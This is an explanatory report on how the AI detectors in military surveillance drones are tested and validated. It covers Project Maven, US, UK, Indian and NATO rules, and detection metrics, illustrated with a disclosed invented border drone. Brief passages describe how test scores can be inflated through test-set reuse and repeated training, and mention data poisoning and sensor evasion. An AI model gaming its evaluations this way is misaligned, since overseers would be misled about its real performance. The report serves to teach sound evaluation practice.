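# Testing and Validating the AI in Military Surveillance Drones

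## What the AI in a surveillance drone does and what it means to test it

For most of the history of surveillance drones, people watched the video themselves. In newer systems, software first searches each frame for people, vehicles and other objects, draws a box around whatever it finds and alerts an operator, who decides what to do. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out, both before and after the software enters service, whether an operator can rely on it for a given mission in given conditions.

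Armed forces turned to software because they had more video than their analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cameras in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars consistently outnumbered the trained analysts available to watch their footage, and some drones filmed round the clock without anyone reviewing the video. Satellite imagery presents the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of Maxar's imagery.

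### Project Maven and the border drones

The best-known programme of this kind is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up in April 2017. Its first task was to speed up and partly automate the analysis of video from tactical and medium-altitude drones. In its first year, the team bought commercial computer-vision algorithms and adapted them to detect, classify and track objects, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia had the models from December 2017.

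Maven is the whole programme, including the vision models that recognise objects in imagery, which are the part that resembles a border drone's software. Maven Smart System is a software platform, built mainly by Palantir, that puts those models' detections on a map beside other intelligence and lets a user order a strike. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the platform a program of record, a formally approved programme in its budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials had until the end of September to complete the handover from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office.

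Border forces want the same thing for a different reason, which is that they have long frontiers and few people to watch them. Krishnan (2026) writes in *India bets big on domestic drones for future warfare* that the 2020 standoff with China in eastern Ladakh exposed how hard it is for India to watch such terrain constantly. The Indian Army has since bought V-BAT drones with AI software for border defence, according to a machine-written entry on the OECD's AI site, *Indian Army Procures Autonomous V-BAT Drones with AI Software for Border Defense* (2026). In August 2026, TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* reported that NATO plans to place sensors and drones along 3,500 km facing Russia and Belarus, where AI would help detect and track threats and people would make the final decision on any strike.

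Much about these systems is secret, so this report uses an invented drone as its example. It patrols 50 km of mountain border at 1,500 metres above the ground, with a day camera and a thermal camera, and flags people and vehicles to an operator in a ground station. The geometry is real, but the drone, the border, and the related incidents and test results are made up.

### One frame, from camera to operator

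Suppose someone is walking up a gully 2.6 km from the point directly below the drone, and so about 3 km from the lens. The day camera records reflected light. The thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it works in the dark, but it shows temperature differences and no colour. When the lens is zoomed in to a view 2 degrees wide and the image is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about 5 cm at that distance. The walker is then about 9 pixels wide and just under 30 tall, and every later step depends on those pixels. If the operator zooms out to 10 degrees to cover more ground, the walker shrinks to about 2 pixels by 6.

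The frame goes to the object detector, which returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "person" or "vehicle", and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the pixels match that class. The score often isn't the probability that the detection is right, although it looks like one. The developer or the operator sets a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it.

A tracker then joins the boxes for each object across successive frames into a single path. It uses the object's movement to predict where it should appear next, then assigns it the new box that fits best. This lets the tracker keep following the walker when a boulder hides them for a few frames. When the matching goes wrong, the tracker records one walker as two, or two as one.

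To be useful, the system must also locate the walker on a map. It uses the drone's position and the camera's direction to extend a line from the lens until it meets a stored model of the terrain. A given pointing error shifts the estimated location more as the camera tilts away from the vertical. For a height *h*, a camera angle *θ* from the vertical and a pointing error *Δθ* in radians, the location error on flat ground is roughly *h*·*Δθ*/cos²*θ*. One degree of pointing error shifts the estimated location by about 26 metres if the camera points straight down, and by about 105 metres at the 60 degrees of this example. In mountains, that can put the walker on the wrong side of a ridge or of the border. Another method matches the picture against reference imagery with known coordinates. The National Academies describe a US Air Force prototype, APIGEE, that does this matching with deep learning.

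The alert usually comes from a hand-written rule, such as one triggered by any track of a person that lasts two seconds within a kilometre of the line. The operator receives a picture, a class and a position, then confirms or dismisses the alert or steers the camera for a better look. In Maven Smart System, the detection appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and analysts remain responsible for checking the label, according to CSIS.

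The software gives each box only a class label, such as "vehicle". Shabibi writes that during a US raid in Barisha, Syria, in 2019, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor said that they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. The label "vehicle" was correct on either account, and a score for finding vehicles gives no information about who is inside them.

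### Why nobody can read the detector's rule

An engineer can check the alert rule line by line but can't check the detector that way, because nobody wrote its rule. The detector starts as a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

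People prepare the training data by drawing a box around every person and vehicle in a large collection of images and naming what each box contains. These labels serve as ground truth, the record of what was really there. A training program runs the function on a batch of the images, measures how far the resulting boxes are from the labels, adjusts all the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, and moves on to the next batch. After many rounds, the output closely matches the labels. Developers hope it will also be accurate on images from outside the collection.

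The system's logic comes from patterns in the training data, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI. No one specifies what a person looks like from 3 km away. The manual also states that several training runs on the same data can produce different models.

Testers can't validate a model just by inspecting its code and parameters. Suppose nearly every vehicle in the training images stood on a road. The model could then score well by relying partly on the road, and no line of code or single parameter would reveal this. Testers would find the problem by running the model on images of vehicles away from roads, such as a truck parked under trees.

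Testing every possible input is also impossible. The number of different images that a modest thermal camera can produce, at 640 by 512 pixels and 256 shades of grey, has about 789,000 digits. Most of those images are meaningless speckle, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list.

Testers can't try ordinary machines in every condition either, but physics lets them fill the gaps. An aircraft that handles well at 2,000 and at 3,000 metres will handle well at 2,500. Where behaviour does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers know in advance where to look. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that with many learned models, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Failures may be scattered inside the operating envelope as well as at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where. The operating envelope is the stated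 range of terrain, weather, light, altitude, targets and interference in which the system has to work.

Testing the AI in a representative sample of conditions gives a fair estimate of its average performance in those conditions. It gives much weaker evidence about the worst case, so the guidebook advises testing the two separately and deliberately looking for failures in the worst-case tests. For some models, mathematical proofs can also bound the worst error.

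### Verified but not validated

The four words in TEVV overlap in everyday speech. Testing means running the system under chosen conditions and recording the result. Evaluation means judging what the results imply for a decision, such as whether to buy the system. Verification checks the system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits the intended mission and environment. The National Academies, borrowing from the defence analyst D. M. Tate, say that TEVV as a whole "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". On that view, a test score is one premise in an argument that somebody still has to make.

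A detector can be verified without being validated when its specification leaves something out. Suppose the contract for the invented drone requires the detector to find 90 percent of the people in a set of test images. The developer shoots the images between June and September, on brown rock and green slopes, and the detector finds 93 percent. The testers have verified that it meets its specification. In January the force sends the drone to a snowbound pass, where glare washes out the day camera. The people below wear white, or thick clothing that lets little heat through, and sun-warmed boulders glow on the thermal image. The detector might still work well there, but nobody has evidence that it will, so it has not been validated for the pass. Repeating the contract test would not provide that evidence, because the contract does not require testing in snow.

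According to the National Academies, Project Maven began without formal requirements for how well its models should perform, so there was little to verify them against. Users accepted a model when they and the Maven team agreed that it had performed well enough under operational conditions. This was a form of validation, which is arguably more useful than verification, but it relied on the judgement of users who, by the same account, had never worked with AI before.

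The glossary of the Department of Defense guidebook uses "verification" and "validation" more narrowly, applying them to models, simulations and data but not to whole systems. Verifying a training dataset means establishing that its quality is good enough to train a credible model, and validating it means establishing that it supports a model suited to the mission. Accreditation is the official decision, made afterward, that a model or dataset is acceptable for a stated purpose. For example, an office could properly accredit the summer images for summer patrols. In machine learning, however, "validation data" means the examples that developers use to tune a model during training. Good results on those examples are weak evidence that the model is fit for a mission.

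### Who runs the test, and on what

Developmental test takes place while engineers design and build the system. They use it to find faults and check specifications, and for a detector much of it can run on recorded footage. Operational test puts the complete system in the hands of typical users in realistic conditions. For cybersecurity tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) counts maintainers, network administrators and the help desk as typical users, along with the operators. In an operational test of the invented drone, border guards would use it on an ordinary night shift in winter, with their usual radio link, while test staff cross the pass at times the guards don't know.

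For conventional equipment, developmental testing largely comes before operational testing. According to the National Academies, one of the major differences with AI is that there is no clear line between the two, because developers keep updating the software after fielding and each update has to be retested.

A test in any phase can cover the model alone or the system it is part of. The Department of Defense manual provides for both, and requires evaluating the model together with the other components and the people who work with them. One reason to test them together is that developers often compress a model to fit on the drone's small computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one in the laboratory. Also, even when the detector finds the walker, the alert may show the wrong side of the ridge or arrive when the operator is busy with a dozen false ones. Conversely,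 a detector that misses the walker in many frames may serve well enough if the tracker needs only a few. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Tests of the model alone are still useful because they are cheap, testers can repeat them on thousands of images, and they help show which component is at fault. Project Maven used both kinds of test in stages. Vendors supplied their own results, and the Maven team then ran each model on an independent test set of data the vendors had never seen. The models then went through laboratory integration tests, live flights, and finally user acceptance.

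In 2019 or 2020, those layers of testing showed that a new version of a vision model already in the field performed worse than the previous one, although every earlier update had brought an improvement. The team repeated the tests with more data and got the same result. They held the update back, even though operational users needed it at once and the tests might have been wrong. According to the National Academies, an inquiry found that the vendor had lost several key data scientists over a few months, and that their replacements, who knew the model less well, had delivered the new version without testing it enough.

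## What the official rules require to be tested

Project Maven began without formal requirements for its models. A US programme that bought the invented drone today would follow Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 on operational tests of AI, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual sets out what evidence a programme must gather, but it sets no pass mark, so each programme decides for itself what share of people a detector must find.

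Under the rules, the data plan and the test of the complete system "must include" the items listed for them. But the test of the model on its own "may include" its items, so a programme could skip many of them without breaking the rules.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It covers the drone's detector, which learned this way. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or generative AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. The department intends to add both when test procedures mature. If the border force later installed a language model to write a summary of each night's alerts for the commander, the manual would still apply to the detector but would have no procedure for testing the language model.

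The steps below follow the December 2024 text. No revision of it is confirmed, but related rules have changed. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), records an April 2026 change to the instruction that governs the whole acquisition framework. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), prescribes procedures for cyber tests during development.

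### Four sets of images

The programme starts by writing a data management and validation plan. The plan identifies four sets of data and documents how the programme prepared them, their quality and their limits. For the invented drone, the four sets might look like this.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who works with it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teaching the model | Developer | 60,000 labelled frames from summer flights |
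| Validation | Tuning the model during development | Developer | 6,000 more frames from the same flights |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developer and testers | 6,000 frames from other flights that summer |
| Independent test | Judging how the model copes with operational conditions | Testers only | 8,000 frames from the testers' own flights, in summer and winter |

Training data may be real or synthetic (simulated or generated), but nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance. The validation set comes from the same population as the training set. Developers use it to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control learning, such as how much each round of training changes the model's parameters. The test set may also come from that population, and both sides share the test set so that they evaluate the model consistently.

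The independent test set has stricter requirements. It has to represent real operations, use existing scenarios such as the department's planning scenarios, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It also has to mix conditions that the training data covered with conditions it didn't cover, which for this drone means snow.

The developer never sees the independent set, because reusing a test set can inflate a detector's score even without cheating. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the detector, each of which really finds 85 percent of people, and scores them all on the same 400 people in the shared test set. Chance moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points, the standard error √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400). If the versions miss different people, the best of the 20 will on average score nearly two standard errors too high, at about 88 percent. The company delivers that version and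 reports 88 percent in good faith, but it finds only 85 percent of people in fresh images. Versions of one detector usually miss many of the same people, which shrinks this effect, but a developer who studies the misses and trains on similar pictures can inflate the score by much more.

To keep the data separate, the programme manager sets up a "trusted agent" with the testers to help build and maintain the test datasets. The operational test agency, the relevant service's test organisation, must then hold data back for its own use. The manual is unclear about which data, because one paragraph has developers and testers share the test dataset while another has the testers withhold "the test datasets". The second paragraph probably refers to the independent set.

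The rule that the independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three also has a loophole. Two video frames a twenty-fifth of a second apart are separate instances but show almost the same picture. A programme could shuffle the frames from one flight, split them into the four sets and comply with that clause, yet the independent set would test little more than how well the model had memorised that flight. Taking the independent set from separate flights, on other days and over other places, would avoid the problem.

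### From the laboratory to the pass

Tests of the model alone come next, and the manual makes most of them optional. Testers may examine how the model learns, watch for bias and instability during training, and try attacks on it. They may also map what the model can do to what the mission needs.

Testers have to allow for differences between models trained on the same data. They might have the developer train the drone's detector five times and compare the results. If recall, the share of real targets that the system detects, ranges from 84 to 91 percent, the 91 percent figure describes one particular model and is little guide to how the next update will perform. A developer whose model falls short may repeat the training until it reaches the figure in the programme's requirements.

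Testing the model inside the system is compulsory. Testers load the detector onto the hardware it will fly on, or a planned simulation of it, run it through operational test cases and work out the consequences of its errors. Many systems contain several models, and the manual has testers consider each one as well as their combined result, which can matter more than any individual result. Suppose a drone has one detector for its day camera and another for its thermal camera, and each finds 90 percent of people at dusk. If their misses are unrelated, a rule that requires both to agree will find 81 percent, while a rule that accepts either will find 99 percent but produce more false alarms. The individual test results for the two models don't include either of these combined figures.

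When conditions are too rare or dangerous to fly in on purpose, the manual allows tests that combine live equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. The simulation itself must first be verified, validated and accredited, with particular attention to how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings.

Operational testing then determines whether the system is effective, meaning that the force can do its mission with it, and suitable, meaning that the force can keep it working in service. Much of the manual's list concerns the operator. Testers have to find out whether a border guard can predict what the system will do, notice when it has left its operating envelope and react in time. This is hard with a detector because when fog fills the valley and the detector stops finding people, the guard's screen looks the same as on a quiet night. A useful test would send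 someone through the fog and record whether the guard suspected that the detector was missing people.

Testers must also define in advance what counts as enough testing. The manual's examples are measures of how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will be used. Live-fire testing, which is separate, examines how well equipment survives attack. For AI, it must include data poisoning (tampering with the data behind a model) and evasion (fooling the sensor).

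The last step continues for as long as the drone flies. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing, and the programme manager must set criteria that trigger a new operational test after fielding. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in what the sensors take in, and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual requires a trigger for retesting but leaves the exact threshold to the programme. The border force might decide, for instance, to retest whenever snow covers more than 40 percent of the ground.

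### Advice from two guidebooks

The Pentagon has also published two guidebooks on developmental test, which offer good advice but are not binding. The manual is binding, so a programme that gave the independent test set to the developer would breach it.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is for government test teams. The manual describes what testers should do with a model. The guidebook's main addition is that they should be involved from the start of development, while they can still influence the requirements. A requirement to "detect people reliably" is too vague to test, but one to find 90 percent of walking adults at 2 to 3 km, by day and night, with and without snow, is testable in principle. Under the guidebook, testers should also ask whether anyone could build a workable test programme around the requirement. For example, whether they can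 test in snow depends on the time of year and the budget.

The same guidebook excludes what it calls procedural AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people, because to a tester they are "just software". The drone's alert rule is one of these programs, so the team can test it with ordinary software tests and keep the newer methods for the detector. Like the manual, the guidebook's first release leaves generative AI for later, along with a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning.

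The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically and independently. It excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so a detector that only alerts a guard probably falls outside it. The guidebook would probably apply if the force let the detector steer the drone toward whatever it found. A boulder mistaken for a person could then draw the aircraft away from the rest of the border without anyone deciding to send it there. According to the guidebook, removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

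Teams testing an alert-only drone can still borrow from it. Its methods include adversarial tests, task-by-task certification, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the AI during use and switches to a simpler fallback when the AI can't be trusted. It also recommends assurance cases, structured arguments that link a claim about the system to the evidence for it. For the drone, the claim might be that the detector is good enough for the winter pass, and the argument would have to explain why images from three winter flights support that claim.

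### Britain, India and NATO

Countries' rules differ most on who does the testing, what counts as good enough, and who may accept the remaining risk. In the United States, the services' operational test agencies run the operational tests. The Pentagon's own test office, whose staff the department cut in 2025, reviews and approves the test documents for programmes on an oversight list. Systems are judged on whether they are effective and suitable for the mission, as measured by figures that the programme chose.

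The manual has testers characterise and report the remaining risk, but does not authorise them to accept it on the force's behalf. Lugo and Davis (2026) write in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that in software programmes, an official called the decision authority approves each stage and accepts the programme's risk.

Britain's counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its list of what it covers starts with software that detects objects for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). The list also includes reinforcement learning and large language models, so a single directive would still cover a British drone with an automatic report-writer. Because the directive is so broad, it gives less detail about procedure.

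The British directive has three datasets, while the American manual has four. Developers use training data and test data, and an independent verification team checks the model with verification data. Where possible, the team should collect its data separately from the training data, and include cases inside, on and beyond the edge of the operating envelope. Separate collection is a stricter standard than "no common instance", but the directive only recommends it ("should"), whereas it requires the three sets to be kept separate ("must").

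The UK Ministry of Defence requires programmes to set performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with confidence proportionate to the consequences of failure. Where the AI replaces people or older software, programmes must also consider the existing targets. They may then argue that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning no worse overall than what it replaces.

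An "overall" detection rate can hide poor performance in some seasons. Suppose guards who watch raw video find 70 percent of crossers all year round, while the detector finds 85 percent in the eight months without snow and 45 percent in the other four. If crossings are spread evenly, the detector averages nearly 72 percent and passes, even though it is much worse than the guards for a third of the year. Smugglers could time their crossings for those months. The directive guards against this by requiring verification and validation to cover the whole operating envelope, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. A programme that reported only the annual average would not meet that requirement.

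Britain is most specific about who accepts the remaining risk. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, based on how likely and how serious the harm would be with controls in place. The rating determines how senior the approver must be, and the highest-rated cases go to ministers. If severe harms are already occurring, the organisation must halt the system until it can manage them.

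India's defence ministry launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. They give an Indian tester a list of qualities to look for in systems such as the AI software on the army's new V-BAT drones. To turn the principles into a test, someone still has to decide what recall the software needs in a given setting, such as a ridge in Ladakh, who will test it, and which officer may accept a shortfall.

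NATO also has principles for the responsible use of AI. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard in November 2024. The ministry described how allies' ethical and technical rules should fit together as "a live discussion". When British forces use AI that another country built, a British officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, even if the ally has already approved it. A drone system that NATO plans to station along its eastern border could therefore need to be accepted by several countries, each on the basis of different evidence.

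### What two reviews of the rules found

Lugo and Davis looked for gaps in American guidance by simulating the purchase of an invented targeting programme, modelled partly on Project Maven. They followed it through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For comparison, they took a conventional flight-planning program through the same process. At five points, they rated the official guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

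Only testing was rated "explicit", and that rating relied on supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office, which advise on testing a model whose behaviour varies. The core instructions assume software that behaves predictably, so a team that didn't know about the supplementary documents could easily write an old-fashioned pass-or-fail test plan. The other four areas, which were data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight, were rated "partial". The flight planner caused little trouble in any of the five areas, which suggests that the gaps have to do with AI and don't just reflect general vagueness in the rules.

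Suppose the border drone begins to miss people after an update in March. The fault could lie in the new training images, the model's parameters, a software library or a setting on the aircraft. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement for a record that ties each release to all of these. Without this traceability, investigators would have to guess the cause. Maven's team at least knew which vendor had delivered the version that performed worse.

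The study's ratings call for some caution because one analyst did all the coding, with no second analyst to check the judgements, and the study covers nothing past the planning stage. Its list of governing documents also omits DoD Manual 5000.101, which calls for data cards (short documents on a dataset's sources and limits) and a monitoring plan with triggers for new tests. Including the manual would probably have improved the ratings for data and upkeep, but it would not have supplied the missing thresholds, which the manual also leaves to each programme.

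For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) screened 26 documents, mostly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. They examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and identified eight in total. Testers assume, for example, that they can specify the inputs in advance, that repeated trials come from a stable process, and that a human operator can step in to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

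According to the analysis, all eight are weakened by agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. A programme could complete every required test of such a system and still have poor grounds for predicting how it will behave in service. This was inferred from documents and about a dozen interviews, without testing any systems or having access to classified practice. The problem is already practical, because in June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence systems continuously and present commanders with options.

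Richard and colleagues exclude classical machine learning from their analysis, so their findings do not cover the drone's detector. A detector with fixed parameters and no memory between frames fits most of the eight assumptions quite well. It performs one task and does not seek out information.

It is still doubtful that test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. The review describes this assumption as already fragile for machine learning in service, because the surroundings can change while the model stays the same, for example when the first snow falls on a mountain pass.

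## Detections, false alarms and the operator who acts on them

To set its own pass mark, a programme first has to decide what to count.

Suppose the invented drone's tracker follows 10,000 objects in one night. Ten are people crossing the border, and the other 9,990 are sheep, bushes, boulders and patches of warm ground. The system flags 9 of the 10 people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else.

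| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person crossing | 9 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| Anything else | about 100 false positives (FP) | about 9,890 true negatives (TN) |

Testers combine these counts into several measures, which give very different impressions of the same night.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Share of real people that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
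| Precision | Share of alerts that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 8% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other objects that the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all objects that the system gets right | (TP + TN) / all objects | 99% |

Accuracy is the least useful of the four measures. A system that never raised an alert would be right about all 9,990 of the other objects and score 99.9 percent, higher than the working detector's score. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems illustrates this with a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

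Recall does not count false alarms, so a system that flagged all 10,000 objects would score 100 percent. A system that raised a single correct alert all night and missed the other nine people would score 100 percent on precision, which does not count missed people. A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds small, but across 9,990 objects it means about 100 false alarms. Recall can also be calculated only when someone knows about the people the system missed. Testers know this when they have sent the walkers themselves, but nobody knows it on an ordinary night.

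Developers sometimes combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. It gives the two equal weight, and the guidebook cautions that commanders rarely do. A detector with 90 percent precision and 50 percent recall has the same F1 score, 0.64, as one with 50 percent precision and 90 percent recall. On this border, the first would miss five people a night and raise about one false alarm every two nights, while the second would miss one person and raise nine false alarms a night.

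### How developers score boxes

Developers usually report other figures, which measure the detector's boxes on single frames rather than its alerts. To score a box, testers compare it with the box a human labeller drew around the same person, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of search-and-rescue detectors, counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, a common choice.

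That rule is stricter for small targets. The walker from the first section, seen zoomed in, fills a box about 9 pixels wide and 28 tall. If the detector's box is the right size but 3 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the detection counts. At 4 pixels it fails. When the operator zooms out and the walker shrinks to 2 pixels by 6, a sideways error of one pixel lowers the IoU to 0.33, and the testers record a miss and a false alarm, even though a guard looking at the screen would easily find the walker.

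Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, use a looser rule. They count a hit if the centre of the detector's box falls inside the labelled box enlarged by 1.5 pixels on each side. Recall figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even when both come from the same photographs.

Average precision summarises a detector's performance across all its possible thresholds. In the simplest version, testers sort the boxes from highest score to lowest and note the precision so far at each correct box. They add these figures and divide by the number of people who were really in the images. If there are four people and the detector draws five boxes, ranked right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed fourth person adds nothing, so the average precision is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average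 precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes, and mAP50 uses an IoU of 0.5.

Mean average precision (mAP) is a reasonable way to compare two detectors in a laboratory. But the drone flies with one threshold, and a detector can get a high mAP from its performance at thresholds the force would never use. The mean can also hide poor performance on one class. Scores of 0.9 for vehicles and 0.5 for people average to a respectable 0.7, even if nearly everyone crosses the border on foot. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report mAP50, but also choose one threshold per detector on clear images and keep it for every later test, because a deployed system needs a fixed threshold before the mission.

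Scores for single frames don't convert easily into a guard's workload. At 25 frames a second, one false detection per frame adds up to 90,000 an hour. These might all come from one boulder, in which case the tracker would join them into a single alert, or they might come from thousands of different objects. The force needs to know the number of separate alerts. Venkat and Anjali report false detections per frame, which they point out is a different quantity.

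### Where to set the threshold

With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also produces more false alarms. Testers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with recall on the vertical axis, the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and one point for each threshold. On an average night, four points on the invented drone's curve might look like this.

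| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | People flagged | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 999 | 1% |
| Low | 0.90 | 0.01 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 0.70 | 0.001 | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Very high | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 5 | 1 | 83% |

A contract that pays for recall alone encourages the company to choose the very low threshold. The Department of Defense guidebook warns of this with a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the developer's reward depends on catching every attack, the training process penalises misses heavily and the false alarm rate rises, possibly until the system is unusable on real missions. On the border, the very low threshold would give the guard about 1,000 alerts a night. To check each one, the guard has to steer the camera back and look. If that takes two minutes, checking them all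 would take more than 33 hours. In practice the guard would stop checking, so the 99 percent recall would be worth very little.

The table also shows how many false alerts come with each extra person flagged. Going from the high threshold to the low one flags two more people and adds 90 false alerts, or 45 per person. Going from the low threshold to the very low one flags about one more person and adds 900. The force might well accept the first change but not the second, depending on how bad a missed crossing is compared with a wasted check. The guidebook says that developers generally can't set such limits by themselves.

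It suggests that developers train several experimental models, with different penalties for misses and false alarms, to map out the possible trade-offs, and warns that the bend in the curve, which seems to offer the best compromise, may be the wrong choice for the mission. On this drone's curve, the bend is near a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. That point looks excellent on the plot because 0.01 is very close to the axis, but the plot doesn't show the number of sheep, which determines how many false alarms that rate would produce.

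### Why rare targets need a stricter pass mark

Precision depends on how common the targets are as well as on the detector. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of tracked objects that are people, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). On the border *p* is 0.001, which gives the 8 percent. If the same detector, at the same threshold, watched a busy footpath where 1,000 of the 10,000 tracked objects were people, it would raise 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, a precision of 91 percent. On a test set where half the objects were people, its precision would be 99 percent. A company could report the 99 percent in good faith even though 11 out of 12 of the system's alerts on the border would be false.

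For about half the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate has to fall roughly tenfold, to 0.001. With recall still at 0.90, the guard would then get 9 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 47 percent. Raising the threshold can't achieve this, because on the curve above it would also cut recall to 0.70. The force would need a better detector or a second check on its output.

One sensible way to write the requirement is to start with the guard's workload. If a guard can properly check 30 alerts a night and about 10 are real, the system can raise at most 20 false ones. On a night when the tracker follows about 10,000 objects, that means a false-positive rate of no more than 0.2 percent. In June, when shepherds bring their flocks up and the tracker follows 50,000 objects, the same rate would produce 100 false alerts, which might be far too many. So the contract should limit the number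 of false alerts per night in stated conditions and also set a minimum recall.

A comparison with people, such as Britain's "no worse overall" test, is a poor substitute for these numbers. The American guidebook warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the best guard or the average guard, and to their best performance or their usual one.

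Even a well-chosen detection threshold may fail when the drone moves to a new location. Venkat and Anjali, of the company Numberz.ai, trained a small standard detector, YOLO11n, on photographs from mountain search exercises. They set its threshold at one location to allow 0.5 or 1 false detections per frame, then tested it unchanged at other locations. It produced 1.7 times the target number of false detections in one run and more than three times the target in another. The testers of the border drone would therefore need to use the same threshold that the force will use in flight, and test it at locations where nobody has tuned it.

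Results from real searches are worse than the benchmarks suggest. Venkat and Anjali describe how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector over 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had scored 78.6 percent precision and 84.0 percent recall on a standard set of search photographs. In the real search, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. Some of the false alarms probably occurred because a missing person appears in very few frames of a real search, if any, but that doesn't explain why the detector missed the searchers.

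A second check can do better than any threshold. Venkat and Anjali had a small detector pick out the 16 most promising pieces of each frame and a larger model on the ground re-score them. Recall rose from 45 to 54 percent, with no clear change in false detections. The larger model received only those 16 pieces, however, so it could not find anyone outside them. On the border drone, the second check is the guard, who likewise cannot find people the detector missed when working only from alerts.

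### The guard and the detector as one system

The force needs to know how many crossers the detector and the guard catch together. If the detector flags 9 of the 10 people and the guard accepts 80 percent of the true alerts, the team catches about 7. If the guard also accepts 5 percent of the 100 false alerts each night, a patrol goes out five times a night for nothing.

Guards can rely on the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on it too much, for example by accepting a wrong alert or assuming the border is empty because no alert has appeared. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines disuse as rejecting correct advice, such as an alert about a real walker. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, distinguish trust, the user's attitude,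 from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A guard's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

That is hard if nobody tells the guard what the system can do. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, notes that forces often deploy automation with little input from its military users, who then learn little about its features and capabilities.

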